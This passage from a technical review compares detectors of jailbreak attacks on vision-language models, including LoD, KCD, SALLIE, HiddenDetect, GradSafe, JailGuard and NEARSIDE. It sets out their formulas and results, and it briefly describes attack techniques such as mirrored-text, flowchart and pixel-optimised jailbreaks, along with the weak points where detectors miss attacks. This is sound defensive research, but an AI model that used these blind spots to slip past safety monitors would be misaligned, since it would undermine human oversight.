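Anomaly detection could still work. The formula applies to any representation the detector uses, and an X-ray could look ordinary in a different one. If a detector first discarded everything about the input except signs of harm, an unusual result would be much better evidence of an attack.

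### Looking for anomalies in signs of harm

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows this approach with a two-part method called Learning to Detect (LoD).

The first is a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the backbone. Each takes the last-token representation e at its layer and estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

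C(e) = sigmoid(wᵀe + b)

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues learn each classifier's w and b from 100 pairs of harmless and harmful inputs. The harmless questions come from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday images, and the harmful ones from AdvBench. An image generator supplies a matching picture for each. LoD keeps only layers where the classifier is right on at least 90% of validation examples, so it reduces an input to a short list of probabilities, at most one per layer.

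The second part is an autoencoder trained on the lists from 320 harmless inputs. As in JailDAM, the detector flags inputs with a high reconstruction error. Suppose three layers remain and harmless inputs typically produce probabilities near (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). If an attack produces (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) and the autoencoder reconstructs the usual harmless pattern, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.35. A harmless input at (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) would have an error of 0.01. An X-ray question shouldn't raise the error because of its topic alone, as long as the classifiers give it low probabilities.

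LoD's classifiers learn from harmful examples, so it is not strictly a one-class detector. But those examples are plain requests with no jailbreak technique applied, so every attack type in the test is new to the detector. On average, the classifiers' probabilities for attacks fell between those for harmless inputs and those for plain harmful requests, which suggests that a jailbreak weakens the signs of harm in the hidden states without removing them.

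Liang and colleagues tested the layer probabilities and the autoencoder separately. When they gave the autoencoder the raw hidden states from all layers instead of the probabilities, performance fell more than with any other change. This supports the case against raw novelty, but an autoencoder trained on 320 examples might fail simply because the raw input is so large (32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in LLaVA). When they removed the autoencoder and used a separate threshold for each layer's probability, the average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88 across the three backbones, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the full method.

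### How LoD did on unseen attacks

The test includes JOOD, the out-of-distribution attack mentioned earlier, and five other attacks that use quite different techniques. MML disguises the request, for example by mirroring text in an image, and asks the model to decode it. HADES combines constructed images with optimised changes to their pixels. VAJM optimises an image's pixels, and UMK optimises both an image and text placed before the request. FC-Attack puts the request into a flowchart.

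The harmless test inputs were 400 questions from MM-Vet-v2, a different source from the GQA questions used in training. The table gives AUROC, followed by the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FC-Attack | 0.990 / 48% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.990 / 71% |
| JOOD | 0.967 / 44% | 0.989 / 82% | 0.968 / 77% |
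| HADES | 0.999 / 98% | 0.999 / 98% | 0.998 / 100% |
| MML | 0.965 / 0% | 0.925 / 0% | 0.880 / 0% |
| VAJM | 0.996 / 80% | 1.000 / 100% | 0.994 / 94% |
| UMK | 0.976 / 22% | 0.989 / 79% | 0.992 / 90% |

The average AUROC was 0.982 for LLaVA, 0.984 for Qwen and 0.971 for CogVLM. Results were nearly the same when Liang and colleagues enlarged the test to all 517 harmless questions and, for most attacks, more than 1,600 attack inputs.

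Despite a high AUROC, LoD caught none of the MML attacks on LLaVA at the strict threshold. An MML attack scored higher than a harmless input about 96% of the time, and LoD caught nearly all of the attacks at a threshold that flags roughly 10% of harmless inputs. MML attacks must therefore score above most harmless inputs but below the few highest-scoring ones. For example, a harmless request to write code that reproduces a figure scored higher than an MML attack. GradSafe caught some MML attacks at the strict threshold, including all of them on CogVLM, so the backbone does contain usable signs of the attack.

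A second paper on LoD, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has nearly the same authors and title. It describes the same two parts and the same amount of training data. It tests five of the six attacks, leaving out FC-Attack, and reports an AUROC between 0.9997 and 1.0000 for every attack on every backbone. The paper on unseen attacks reports scores as low as 0.88 on the same attacks and backbones.

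The competing detectors' scores also differ between the papers. GradSafe's AUROC for JOOD on LLaVA is 0.858 in one and 0.663 in the other, so the test data probably changed as well. The paper on unseen attacks appears to be the later version, with one more attack and additional checks. Its lower figures are safer to cite, and the near-perfect figures in the other paper should not count as independent confirmation.

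### Does LoD avoid the medical-image problem?

In the closest test, Liang and colleagues used harmless questions from MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images. The questions covered art, computer science and mathematics, subjects far from the training data. On LLaVA, their mean anomaly scores were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, respectively. Harmless MM-Vet-v2 questions averaged 0.10, and the attack types averaged from 0.48 to 0.90. The other two backbones showed the same pattern, although the gap between harmless questions and attacks was narrower on CogVLM.

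That is a much better result than JailDAM's on medical questions, where the average was higher for harmless questions than for attacks. But the tests used different subjects, and Liang and colleagues didn't include JailDAM in their comparison. They report only means and standard deviations for the MMMU questions, not the share that LoD would flag.

Harmless questions that sound harmful would be a harder test. The classifiers learn to separate AdvBench requests from GQA questions, such as whether a vehicle in a picture is tall. These differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a classifier could learn to flag words about hacking or weapons. It might then mistake a harmless question about computer security for an attack, and testing on art or mathematics questions can't reveal this problem. Training on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, gave similar results on the same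 attacks, which makes it less likely that the classifiers depend on AdvBench's wording but doesn't test for this kind of false alarm.

Liang and colleagues also tried adding plain harmful requests to the autoencoder's training, with a penalty if it reconstructed them too well. Detection of MML improved on all three backbones, for example from 0.880 to 0.991 on CogVLM, but detection of JOOD declined on all three, for example from 0.989 to 0.900 on Qwen. The average AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less. Harmful examples made a large difference to JailDAM, which otherwise had no measure of harm. LoD's classifiers already provide such a measure, and using harmful examples a second time mainly changed which attacks the detector caught.

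## How do nearest-neighbour detectors weigh harmless against harmful examples?

KCD's difference of distances is closely related to SALLIE's share of harmful neighbours. Much of the difference between the detectors comes from how they prepare the hidden states and how many layers they use.

### How KCD computes its score

KCD uses the last-token representation from one layer, such as layer 16 of LLaVA, where it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. In a conversation with several turns, Hua and colleagues take it from the position after the latest user message. A small network called the learned projection reduces the vector to 256 numbers. KCD then divides the result by its length, so every vector lies on a sphere of radius 1.

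If z is the resulting vector, the score is

s(z) = r_harmless − r_harmful

where r_harmless is the distance from z to its k-th nearest harmless example and r_harmful is the distance to its k-th nearest harmful one. The default is k = 50. If the 50th harmless example is 0.9 away and the 50th harmful one is 0.6 away, the score is 0.3. A positive score means that the input lies closer to the harmful examples, and KCD flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Hua and colleagues use the 50th neighbour instead of the nearest one so that a few odd examples can't decide the result.

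They project the vectors because distances and covariances become unreliable with thousands of coordinates and only a couple of thousand examples, and because many of the coordinates carry information unrelated to harm.

### What the projection learns

The projection is a three-layer network trained on 2,000 labelled inputs. The harmless half consists of 500 instructions from Alpaca, 282 chatbot requests from OpenAssistant, and 218 image questions from MM-Vet. The harmful half consists of 300 requests from AdvBench, 150 role-play prompts from the DAN collection, and 550 attacks from JailbreakV-28K.

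Training minimises the sum of two penalties. The first concerns datasets. If g(x) is the projected vector of input x, the penalty is

L_dataset = Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ + Σ max(0, m − ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖)

The left sum runs over pairs from the same dataset and pulls them together. The right sum runs over pairs from different datasets and pushes them apart until they are at least a margin m from each other. With m = 2, for example, a pair from different datasets costs 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 and nothing at a distance of 3. (Hua and colleagues' text describes this penalty as applying to distances above the margin. Their formula applies it to distances below the margin, which is the only version that would separate the datasets.)

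The other penalty concerns harm. It compares the mean μ of all harmless vectors with the mean of all harmful ones:

L_separation = max(0, M − ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖)

The separation loss falls to zero once the two means are a margin M apart. The total loss is αL_dataset + βL_separation, with α = 1 and β = 5. The balance between the two terms also depends on whether the code averages the dataset loss over pairs. The formula sums over them, and a batch of 64 examples contains 2,016 pairs, so separation may not be five times as influential.

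The separation penalty would be weak by itself. If half of the harmful examples lay on top of the harmless ones and the other half lay 10 units away, the class means would still be 5 units apart. The dataset penalty compensates for this weakness because every training dataset is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so pushing datasets apart also pushes the classes apart.

The network gets much of its training signal from recognising where an input came from. Training pushes Alpaca away from OpenAssistant just as it pushes Alpaca away from AdvBench, although Alpaca and OpenAssistant are both harmless. Hua and colleagues want the projection to preserve the variety of harmless sources, so that unfamiliar harmless inputs stay away from the harmful clusters. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it is computed only on the training sources. Recognising sources also can't help separate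 the harmless and harmful prompts in XSTest, which is part of their test set, because both kinds are written in the same style.

KCD applies the two penalties to the vectors before scaling them to length 1. As the loss is written, the network could reduce it by giving two datasets vectors that differ only in length, and the scaling would then remove that difference.

### MCD puts clusters in place of neighbours

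MCD uses the same projection but summarises each training dataset as a Gaussian cluster with its own mean and covariance matrix. An input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless cluster minus its distance to the nearest harmful one. For example, an input 12 units from Alpaca, its nearest harmless cluster, and 9 units from AdvBench, its nearest harmful cluster, scores 12 − 9 = 3.

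Separate clusters matter because a single Gaussian fitted to both Alpaca and MM-Vet would have its mean between text instructions and image questions, where there may be few examples of either.

Even after the reduction to 256 dimensions, the 150 DAN prompts and the 218 MM-Vet questions are too few for an invertible covariance matrix. MCD therefore applies Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance matrix Σ with a matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

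Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ (tr(Σ) / d) I

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of mixing. The earlier cluster has standard deviations of 3 and 1, so its variances are 9 and 1 and their average is 5. With λ = 0.2, the variances become 8.2 and 1.8. A point 3 units away along the narrow axis now has a distance of 2.2 instead of 3. Shrinkage therefore reduces the influence of directions in which a small sample happened to vary little.

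Hua and colleagues also tried grouping the examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of by dataset. On layer 16 of LLaVA, eight harmless clusters and one harmful cluster did best, with an F1 of 0.922 compared with 0.912 for one cluster per dataset. The researchers suggest that harmless inputs need a finer description than harmful ones. But the gain is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, and AUROC hardly changed. They kept one cluster per dataset for their main results because choosing the best clustering from test scores would have leaked test data into the design.

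### How SALLIE counts votes

SALLIE has no trained network. It first reduces each layer's hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA) to 64, 128, 256 or 512 numbers, or leaves them at full length. It then finds the k stored examples with the highest cosine similarity to the new input, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The layer's score is the share of those neighbours that are harmful:

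p_layer = (number of harmful neighbours) / k

SALLIE averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. For text on Gemma-3, it uses three neighbours at each of 17 layers, or 51 votes in total, so the score can take only 52 values.

Azov and colleagues use a single reference set of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful examples, which includes text, images, jailbreaks and prompt injections. They search this set for both text and image inputs, but use different settings for each.

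Cosine similarity sounds like a different measure from KCD's distance, but for vectors of length 1 the two are linked by

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

The example with the highest cosine similarity is therefore also the closest one on KCD's sphere. Given the same vectors, the two detectors would find the same neighbours.

PCA changes the neighbours even when it discards little. Azov and colleagues used scikit-learn's PCA, which first subtracts the average vector from every input's vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the reference set's average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A large component shared by all inputs can make their cosine similarity high despite their differences, and PCA removes that component.

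### Both scores on graph paper

The graph-paper example has four harmless points at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and four harmful ones at (6,5), (6,6), (7,5) and (7,6). It works for both detectors with k = 3 and ordinary distances. It would not work if each point's vector were scaled to length 1, because the harmless points (1,1) and (2,2) lie in the same direction as the harmful point (6,6), and all three would become the same point.

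| New input | Harmful among the 3 nearest | Distance to 3rd harmless | Distance to 3rd harmful | KCD score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (3,2) | 0 of 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| (5,5) | 3 of 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| (2,9) | 3 of 3 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of one half for SALLIE's share and 0 for KCD's score, the detectors classify all three the same way. Both also flag (2,9), the possible X-ray question that resembles nothing in the reference set. SALLIE gives it the same score as (5,5). KCD gives it a lower score than (5,5) because it subtracts the distances, but still flags it because it lies nearer to the harmful group. The subtraction cancels unfamiliarity only if an input is about equally far from both classes.

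Now suppose the reference set also contains two harmful examples at (3,2.5) and (3.5,2), right beside the harmless group. They could be mild questions about investments that a benchmark had labelled harmful. They are now the two nearest neighbours of the input at (3,2), each 0.5 units away, followed by the harmless example at (2,2). SALLIE's share of harmful neighbours rises to two thirds, so it flags the input. KCD uses the third-nearest harmful example, which is still in the distant group, 4.2 units away. Its score is 2.0 − 4.2 = −2.2, so it lets the input through.

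SALLIE averages the shares over layers, which may correct this. If the two stray examples lie near the input at only one of three layers, the shares are 2/3, 0 and 0, and their average of 0.22 is below the threshold. If the stray examples lie near the input at every layer, averaging doesn't help.

The disagreement comes from the choice of k, so it does not show that measuring distances is safer than counting votes. Harmful examples are the majority of the three nearest neighbours exactly when the second-nearest harmful example is closer than the second-nearest harmless one. This is KCD's rule with k = 2 and a threshold of 0. With k = 2, KCD would also have flagged the input, with a score of 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

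The same holds for larger numbers. If there are no ties, a majority vote among 2m − 1 neighbours gives the same answer as KCD with k = m and a threshold of 0, because the class whose m-th nearest example is closer to the input wins the vote. SALLIE's largest setting, k = 11, corresponds to k = 6 in KCD, and KCD's k = 50 corresponds to a vote among 99 neighbours. The equivalence holds only within one layer and one set of vectors, and only at those thresholds. At other thresholds, the distances matter. For example, a KCD threshold of 2.5 would flag (5,5) but not (2,9), which no threshold on SALLIE's share could do.

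Similarly, Azov and colleagues present SALLIE as a simpler design that averages over layers, and don't claim that its use of neighbours is new.

### From distances to a likelihood ratio

The part of Bayes' rule that depends on the input, p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless), is called the likelihood ratio. It is the ideal score according to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. For any false positive rate a developer will accept, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches at least as many harmful inputs as any other rule. Hua and colleagues argue that KCD and MCD approximate this ratio.

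The argument for KCD starts from a standard way of estimating density. Draw a ball around z that just reaches the k-th nearest example of a class. If the class has N examples, the ball contains a share k/N of them. The volume of a ball with radius r in d dimensions is V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball with radius 1. Dividing the share by the volume gives the density:

p(z | class) ≈ k / (N V r^d)

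Both classes use the same k, so k and V cancel when one density is divided by the other:

p(z | harmful) / p(z | harmless) ≈ (N_harmless / N_harmful) × (r_harmless / r_harmful)^d

Taking logarithms gives

log ratio ≈ d log(r_harmless / r_harmful) + log(N_harmless / N_harmful)

The last term is the same for every input, so it only shifts the threshold. It is zero when both classes have the same number of examples, as in Hua and colleagues' training data. The rest of the expression depends on the ratio of the two distances, whereas KCD uses their difference.

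The difference and the logarithm of the ratio always have the same sign, since both are positive when r_harmless is larger. With equal classes and a threshold of 0, KCD therefore makes the same decisions as the likelihood ratio. But it can rank inputs differently, as two more inputs on the graph paper show:

| New input | Distance to 3rd harmless | Distance to 3rd harmful | KCD score | Likelihood ratio |
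|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (5,5), beside the harmful group | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| (6.5,5.5), at its centre | 6.5 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 85 |
| (12,11), far beyond it | 14.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

KCD gives its highest score to the input at (12,11), which lies far from everything, and the likelihood ratio puts it last.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that KCD leaves out the logarithms. They argue that a score that separates the distances should also separate the likelihoods, because the logarithm is monotonic: a larger distance always has a larger logarithm. This holds for a single distance but not for a difference between two distances, as the counterexample in the table shows.

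Scaling to length 1 limits the problem by keeping all points within 2 units of each other, but doesn't remove it. For example, an input with distances of 1.0 and 0.7 has a KCD score of 0.3 and a distance ratio of about 1.4. An input with distances of 0.4 and 0.2 has a lower score, 0.2, but a higher ratio, 2. The second input lies in a region where harmless and harmful examples are both close by, as might happen with prompts that differ by only a few words. KCD gives too little weight to the evidence in such regions and too much in sparse ones.

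When the two distances are similar, the logarithm of their ratio is roughly their difference divided by their average. KCD's ranking is therefore nearly right as long as most inputs are about equally far from the reference set. A developer could instead use log(r_harmless) − log(r_harmful), which needs no additional data and matches the derivation exactly. Hua and colleagues' ablations don't include this version, so it's unclear whether it would catch more attacks.

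The estimated ratios are useless as probabilities because, in 256 dimensions, a 10% difference between the distances would imply that the input is about 40 billion times likelier under one class. The formula also assumes an even density inside the ball, although with k = 50 and 1,000 examples per class the ball must contain 5% of the class. The ranking by ratio doesn't depend on d, so the inflated numbers don't affect it, but uneven density still can.

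### The same check for MCD and SALLIE

For a Gaussian cluster with Mahalanobis distance D, the log density is −½D² − ½ log|Σ| plus a constant, where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix and measures how spread out the cluster is. The log likelihood ratio of two clusters is therefore

½(D_harmless² − D_harmful²) + ½ log(|Σ_harmless| / |Σ_harmful|)

MCD omits the squares and determinants that appear in the true log likelihood ratio, so its score is not in general monotonically related to that ratio, although Hua and colleagues describe it that way. For example, distances of 10 and 9 give an MCD score of 1, and distances of 3 and 1 give a score of 2. With equally spread clusters, the log likelihood ratios are 9.5 and 4, so the two measures rank these inputs in opposite orders.

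The determinant can matter even when an input is equally distant from both clusters. Suppose a one-dimensional harmless cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and a harmful one has a standard deviation of 4. An input two standard deviations from both means has an MCD score of 0, but the harmless cluster's density there is four times as high. Leaving the determinant out may still be sensible, because estimating it from 150 examples in 256 dimensions would be very unreliable, and small errors in each dimension multiply.

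SALLIE's share of harmful neighbours fits the theory better at a single layer, although Azov and colleagues don't present it this way. All k neighbours lie in one ball, so its volume cancels completely. If h of them are harmful, the estimated likelihood ratio is

[h / (k − h)] × (N_harmless / N_harmful)

For any fixed k and reference set, a larger share of harmful neighbours always means a larger ratio. With 45,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful examples, an input with five harmful neighbours out of 11 has a ratio of 5/6 × 45,000/20,000 ≈ 1.9. This means it is nearly twice as typical of harmful inputs as of harmless ones. Most of its neighbours are harmless only because the reference set contains more harmless examples.

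The estimate is coarse because, with 11 neighbours, the share of harmful examples can take only 12 values. Averaging over layers gives a finer score, but the average no longer corresponds to a likelihood ratio in any one space. Adjacent layers also contain similar information, so the estimates from the 17 layers are not independent.

### How much does the learned projection help?

Hua and colleagues compared the projection with PCA and with unreduced hidden states on LLaVA and on InternVL3-8B, another open vision-language model. The table gives AUROC at layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 20 of InternVL3:

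| Backbone and detector | Learned projection | PCA to 32 | PCA to 256 | No reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA, KCD | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| LLaVA, MCD | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| InternVL3, KCD | 0.930 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.846 |
| InternVL3, MCD | 0.950 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.810 |

They call the projection essential, which is fair for InternVL3, but on LLaVA it improves KCD by only 0.016 over raw hidden states. Most of the signal was evidently in the hidden states before the projection was trained, and 32 principal components were enough to retain it.

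The projection improves accuracy more. On LLaVA, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0% for KCD and from 79.1% to 91.0% for MCD. On InternVL3, MCD without the projection was right only 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing on a balanced test, although its AUROC of 0.81 shows that it ranked inputs fairly well. Its threshold was chosen on training data and must have been wrong for the test data. So the projection seems to help partly by keeping scores on a similar scale when the data change.

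Hua and colleagues then varied the weights of the two penalties on layer 16 of LLaVA. Here are the AUROC scores, with the result for unreduced hidden states added for comparison:

| Dataset weight α | Separation weight β | KCD | MCD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.920 | 0.971 |
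| 0 | 5 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.906 |
| No projection | – | 0.961 | 0.950 |

Removing either penalty hurts performance the most, which supports using both. Hua and colleagues also conclude that the method is robust to changes in the weights. The MCD results support this, since every setting with both penalties outperforms the raw hidden states. For KCD, only the chosen setting ranks inputs better than the raw hidden states do without the projection. Every other combination ranks them worse, although nearly all still have somewhat better accuracy and F1.

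KCD's AUROC also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 for the settings that use both penalties, so its 0.008 advantage over raw hidden states in this experiment could easily be chance. The scores for the chosen weights are close to the main test results, so Hua and colleagues probably made this comparison on the test set. If they also used it to pick the weights, the main results are slightly inflated. They avoided this problem with MCD by rejecting the best clustering.

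### Results can depend on the random seed

The network starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce quite different detectors. Hua and colleagues attribute this to fitting about 1 million parameters to 2,000 examples and expect the variation to shrink with much more data.

Azov and colleagues trained the projection on several times as many examples, with up to 1,500 from each source. They followed the released code, which uses layers of 512, 256 and 256 units. With a 4,096-number input, these layers would need about 2.3 million weights, so the original network may be larger than Hua and colleagues estimated. The results still varied widely. On Gemma-3, three runs that differed only in the random seed had F1 scores of 0.939, 0.954 and 0.322 on text. On Phi-3.5, F1 for text and images together ranged from 0.847 to 0.955.

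These F1 scores come from a strict threshold that allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data. At such a threshold, a small shift in the detector's scores can change F1 a lot, so the swings in F1 don't prove that the projection's separation of the classes varies as much from run to run. But a developer who trains and deploys a single projection would still be exposed to these swings, so it would be prudent to train several and compare them on validation data.

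SALLIE involves no random training, so it always produces the same scores with the same backbone, reference set and settings.

### How many dimensions does SALLIE need?

PCA does not use labels, so if harmful and harmless inputs differ mainly in a direction with little variation, it may discard that direction. Text and images occupy different regions in Azov and colleagues' plots, so the leading directions probably reflect whether an input is text or an image as much as they reflect its content.

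Azov and colleagues found that the best number of dimensions on their validation data differed between text and images. For text, the selected settings had 64 dimensions on Gemma-3, 512 on Phi-3.5 and 128 on SmolVLM2. For images, all three backbones did best with no reduction. They also plotted the average miss rate for each number of dimensions, but the plot doesn't show this difference because they averaged over text and images.

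Two of their test results for Gemma-3 text allow a cleaner comparison, because both use three neighbours, layers 0 to 16 and almost the same threshold:

| Dimensions | Attacks caught, of 913 | False alarms, of 600 | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 701 | 36 | 0.850 |
| 256 | 708 | 26 | 0.860 |

The 256-dimension version did slightly better on both counts, although validation had favoured 64. The difference is too small to recommend one over the other. Images may not need the full vectors either. On Gemma-3, Azov and colleagues found a 64-dimension version that nearly tied with the selected one, which uses all 2,560 dimensions and takes far longer to search.

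## How do detectors without stored neighbours compare?

When a new type of attack appears, a developer using SALLIE can add labelled examples of it to the reference set. A developer using KCD can do the same, but may also need to retrain its learned projection. Detectors that store no neighbours have to be updated in other ways, and some may not be updatable.

HiddenDetect, GradSafe and JailGuard need few or no attack examples, because they measure how the backbone reacts to an input. Two other detectors learn from attacks. NEARSIDE, from *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), summarises its training examples as one direction in the hidden states. *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on a small set of coordinates called JailNeurons.

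| Detector | In place of the reference set | Work needed for a new attack type |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | A list of 20 words | No retraining; other words or layers might help |
| GradSafe | Gradients from four prompts | No retraining; other prompts might help |
| JailGuard | The model's answers to eight altered copies of the input | No retraining; other alterations might help |
| NEARSIDE | One direction and a threshold | Collect examples and recompute both |
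| JailNeurons | Selected coordinates and classifier weights | Collect successful attacks, select coordinates again and retrain |

### HiddenDetect: a list of words

Jiang and colleagues first listed the refusal words that appeared most often in a model's answers to harmful image-text prompts. They then multiplied the last-token representation at each layer by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies after its last layer to score every word in its vocabulary. They added any refusal-related words among the five highest-scoring to the list, and repeated this until they found few new ones.

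For a new input, HiddenDetect computes the vocabulary scores v at each layer. It compares them with a vector r that has a 1 for each of the 20 listed words and a 0 for all others:

F = cos(v, r) = (sum of the listed words' scores) / (√20 × ‖v‖)

If the vocabulary had four words and only the first two were on the list, √2 would replace √20. Scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) would then give F = 0.89, and scores of (0, 1, 3, 0) would give 0.22. HiddenDetect sums F over a range of layers, giving the first and last half weight, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

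Jiang and colleagues chose the range of layers using only 12 prompts, six harmful and six harmless. The range runs from the first to the last layer where the gap in F between the two groups is larger than at the model's final layer, which gives layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6. In one comparison, using these layers instead of all layers raised AUROC on FigStep images from 0.64 to 0.83.

HiddenDetect's average AUROC over four test sets was 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. The highest scores were on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, so recognising which dataset an input came from could again have raised the scores. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.87. The six harmful prompts used to choose the detector's layers include one in the style of FigStep and others that resemble MM-SafetyBench, so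 the attack formats weren't entirely new to it.

The word list contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy". A harmless question about a crime novel could therefore raise the score.

A more basic problem is that Jiang and colleagues measured a weaker refusal signal for jailbreak versions of a request than for direct ones. HiddenDetect, which relies on this signal, may therefore be least accurate on the most effective attacks.

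### GradSafe: what it would take to answer "Sure"

Xie and colleagues introduced GradSafe in 2024 for text-only models, and Hua and colleagues adapted it to images. GradSafe pairs the input with the answer "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would make this answer more likely. The idea is that a model trained to refuse would have to change in similar ways for all harmful requests.

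Before use, GradSafe calculates gradients for two harmful and two harmless prompts, and averages the harmful prompts' gradients to form a reference. It then compares each prompt's gradient with the reference separately for each row and column of the parameter matrices. It keeps the rows and columns where the average cosine similarity is more than 1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. For example, a row with averages of 0.9 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones would qualify. GradSafe flags a new input if its mean similarity to the reference over the rows and columns kept is above 0.25.

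A successful jailbreak may weaken this signal too, because the model is already likely to comply and the gradient may not point the same way as it does for a request the model would refuse. The fixed threshold is another difficulty. In Hua and colleagues' test on LLaVA, GradSafe caught 97% of attacks but flagged 65% of harmless inputs.

### JailGuard: answers to altered copies

JailGuard (Zhang et al., 2023) relies on jailbreaks being fragile. If a small change to the input makes the model switch between refusing and complying, its answers will differ more than they would for a harmless input.

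In Hua and colleagues' implementation, JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the input. It alters text by translating it or inserting punctuation or other characters, and it alters images by rotating them, blurring them or reducing their range of colours. The model answers every copy, and a separate language-processing tool measures how similar the answers are. JailGuard converts these similarities into divergences and flags the input if the largest divergence exceeds 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images.

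JailGuard needs only the model's answers, so unlike the other four detectors, it could work through a commercial interface. But it can't flag an input before the model produces output, because it needs all eight answers to decide.

Hua and colleagues looked into why JailGuard did so badly on Qwen2.5-VL, where its AUROC was 0.44, below chance. They found that divergence can be low for attacks and high for harmless inputs:

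- **The model refuses every copy.** This often happened with images whose pixels an attacker had optimised. JailGuard sees no divergence and misses the attack, although the user gets no harmful answer.
- **The model answers every copy.** JailGuard again sees no divergence, but this time the attack has worked. One example asked for ways to predict people's personalities from their faces.
- **Two answers start with the same refusal.** Some prompts tell the model to moralise first and then answer anyway. If one answer stops after the refusal and another continues with harmful content, the long shared opening can hide the difference.
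- **A harmless answer changes.** Rotating a photo can change what the model sees in it. For a blurry CAPTCHA, the model gave a different reading each time, including "takrth 1863" and "lartc 1863".

A developer could drop rotation to avoid some false alarms, but that would not help with an attack that survives every alteration. Hua and colleagues caution that their configuration may not be the best and that results depend heavily on how safe the backbone is. For instance, FigStep often succeeded on every copy with LLaVA.

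### NEARSIDE: one direction

Huang and colleagues studied images with optimised pixel changes. They built RADAR, a dataset of 4,000 pairs, each consisting of an attacked and an unaltered image with the same text. They kept a pair only if two judge models both classified the answer to the attacked image as harmful and the answer to the unaltered one as harmless. The dataset has 500 training pairs and 1,500 test pairs for each of two target models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

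If E is the last-token representation after the final layer, NEARSIDE computes

D = average of (E_attacked − E_unaltered)

over the training pairs. It flags a new input if the projection E · D / ‖D‖ exceeds a threshold t, which is the average projection of all the training inputs.

NEARSIDE works much like a nearest-neighbour detector that stores one example per class, the class average. The average difference equals the difference between the two class averages, and t lies halfway between their projections. NEARSIDE therefore flags exactly those inputs that are nearer to the average attacked input than to the average unaltered one.

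In the graph-paper example, the class averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 5.5), so D is (5, 4) and the threshold is 5.3. The input at (5, 5), beside the harmful examples, scores 7.0. The possible X-ray question at (2, 9) scores nearly the same, 7.2, because moving at right angles to D does not change the score, however far the input is from either class.

On the RADAR dataset, NEARSIDE classified 83.1% of inputs correctly for LLaVA and 93.5% for MiniGPT-4, where guessing would get about 50%. These figures cover only attacks that use optimised images. They measure something different from the accuracy of KCD or SALLIE, because RADAR takes its text from collections of harmful requests and derogatory sentences and labels a harmful request with an ordinary photo as benign. NEARSIDE therefore learns to detect the altered image rather than the harmful request.

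RADAR is also a poor basis for estimating false alarms on ordinary questions. In every pair, the attacked input produced a harmful answer and the unaltered input produced a harmless one, presumably often a refusal. D may therefore partly measure whether the model is about to comply, so an ordinary question that the model would answer could also score high.

Adding a new attack type only requires updating an average, but one direction may not suit several attacks. If one type shifts hidden states by (4, 0) and another by (−4, 0), the average shift over equal numbers of each is zero, so the detector has no direction to use.

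### JailNeurons: coordinates that turn "Sure" into "Sorry"

Gan and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on single layers. The classifiers were nearly perfect on new inputs from the collections used in training, but on Janus-Pro, no layer's classifier was more than 80% accurate on every one of the six test collections. They suspected that most coordinates carry information unrelated to jailbreaks and that one layer contains too little of the information that distinguishes different attacks.

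To find the relevant coordinates, they use attacks that have already succeeded on the backbone. For one layer at a time, they give each coordinate a mask value between 0 and 1. If o is the layer's output and m is the list of mask values, the next layer receives

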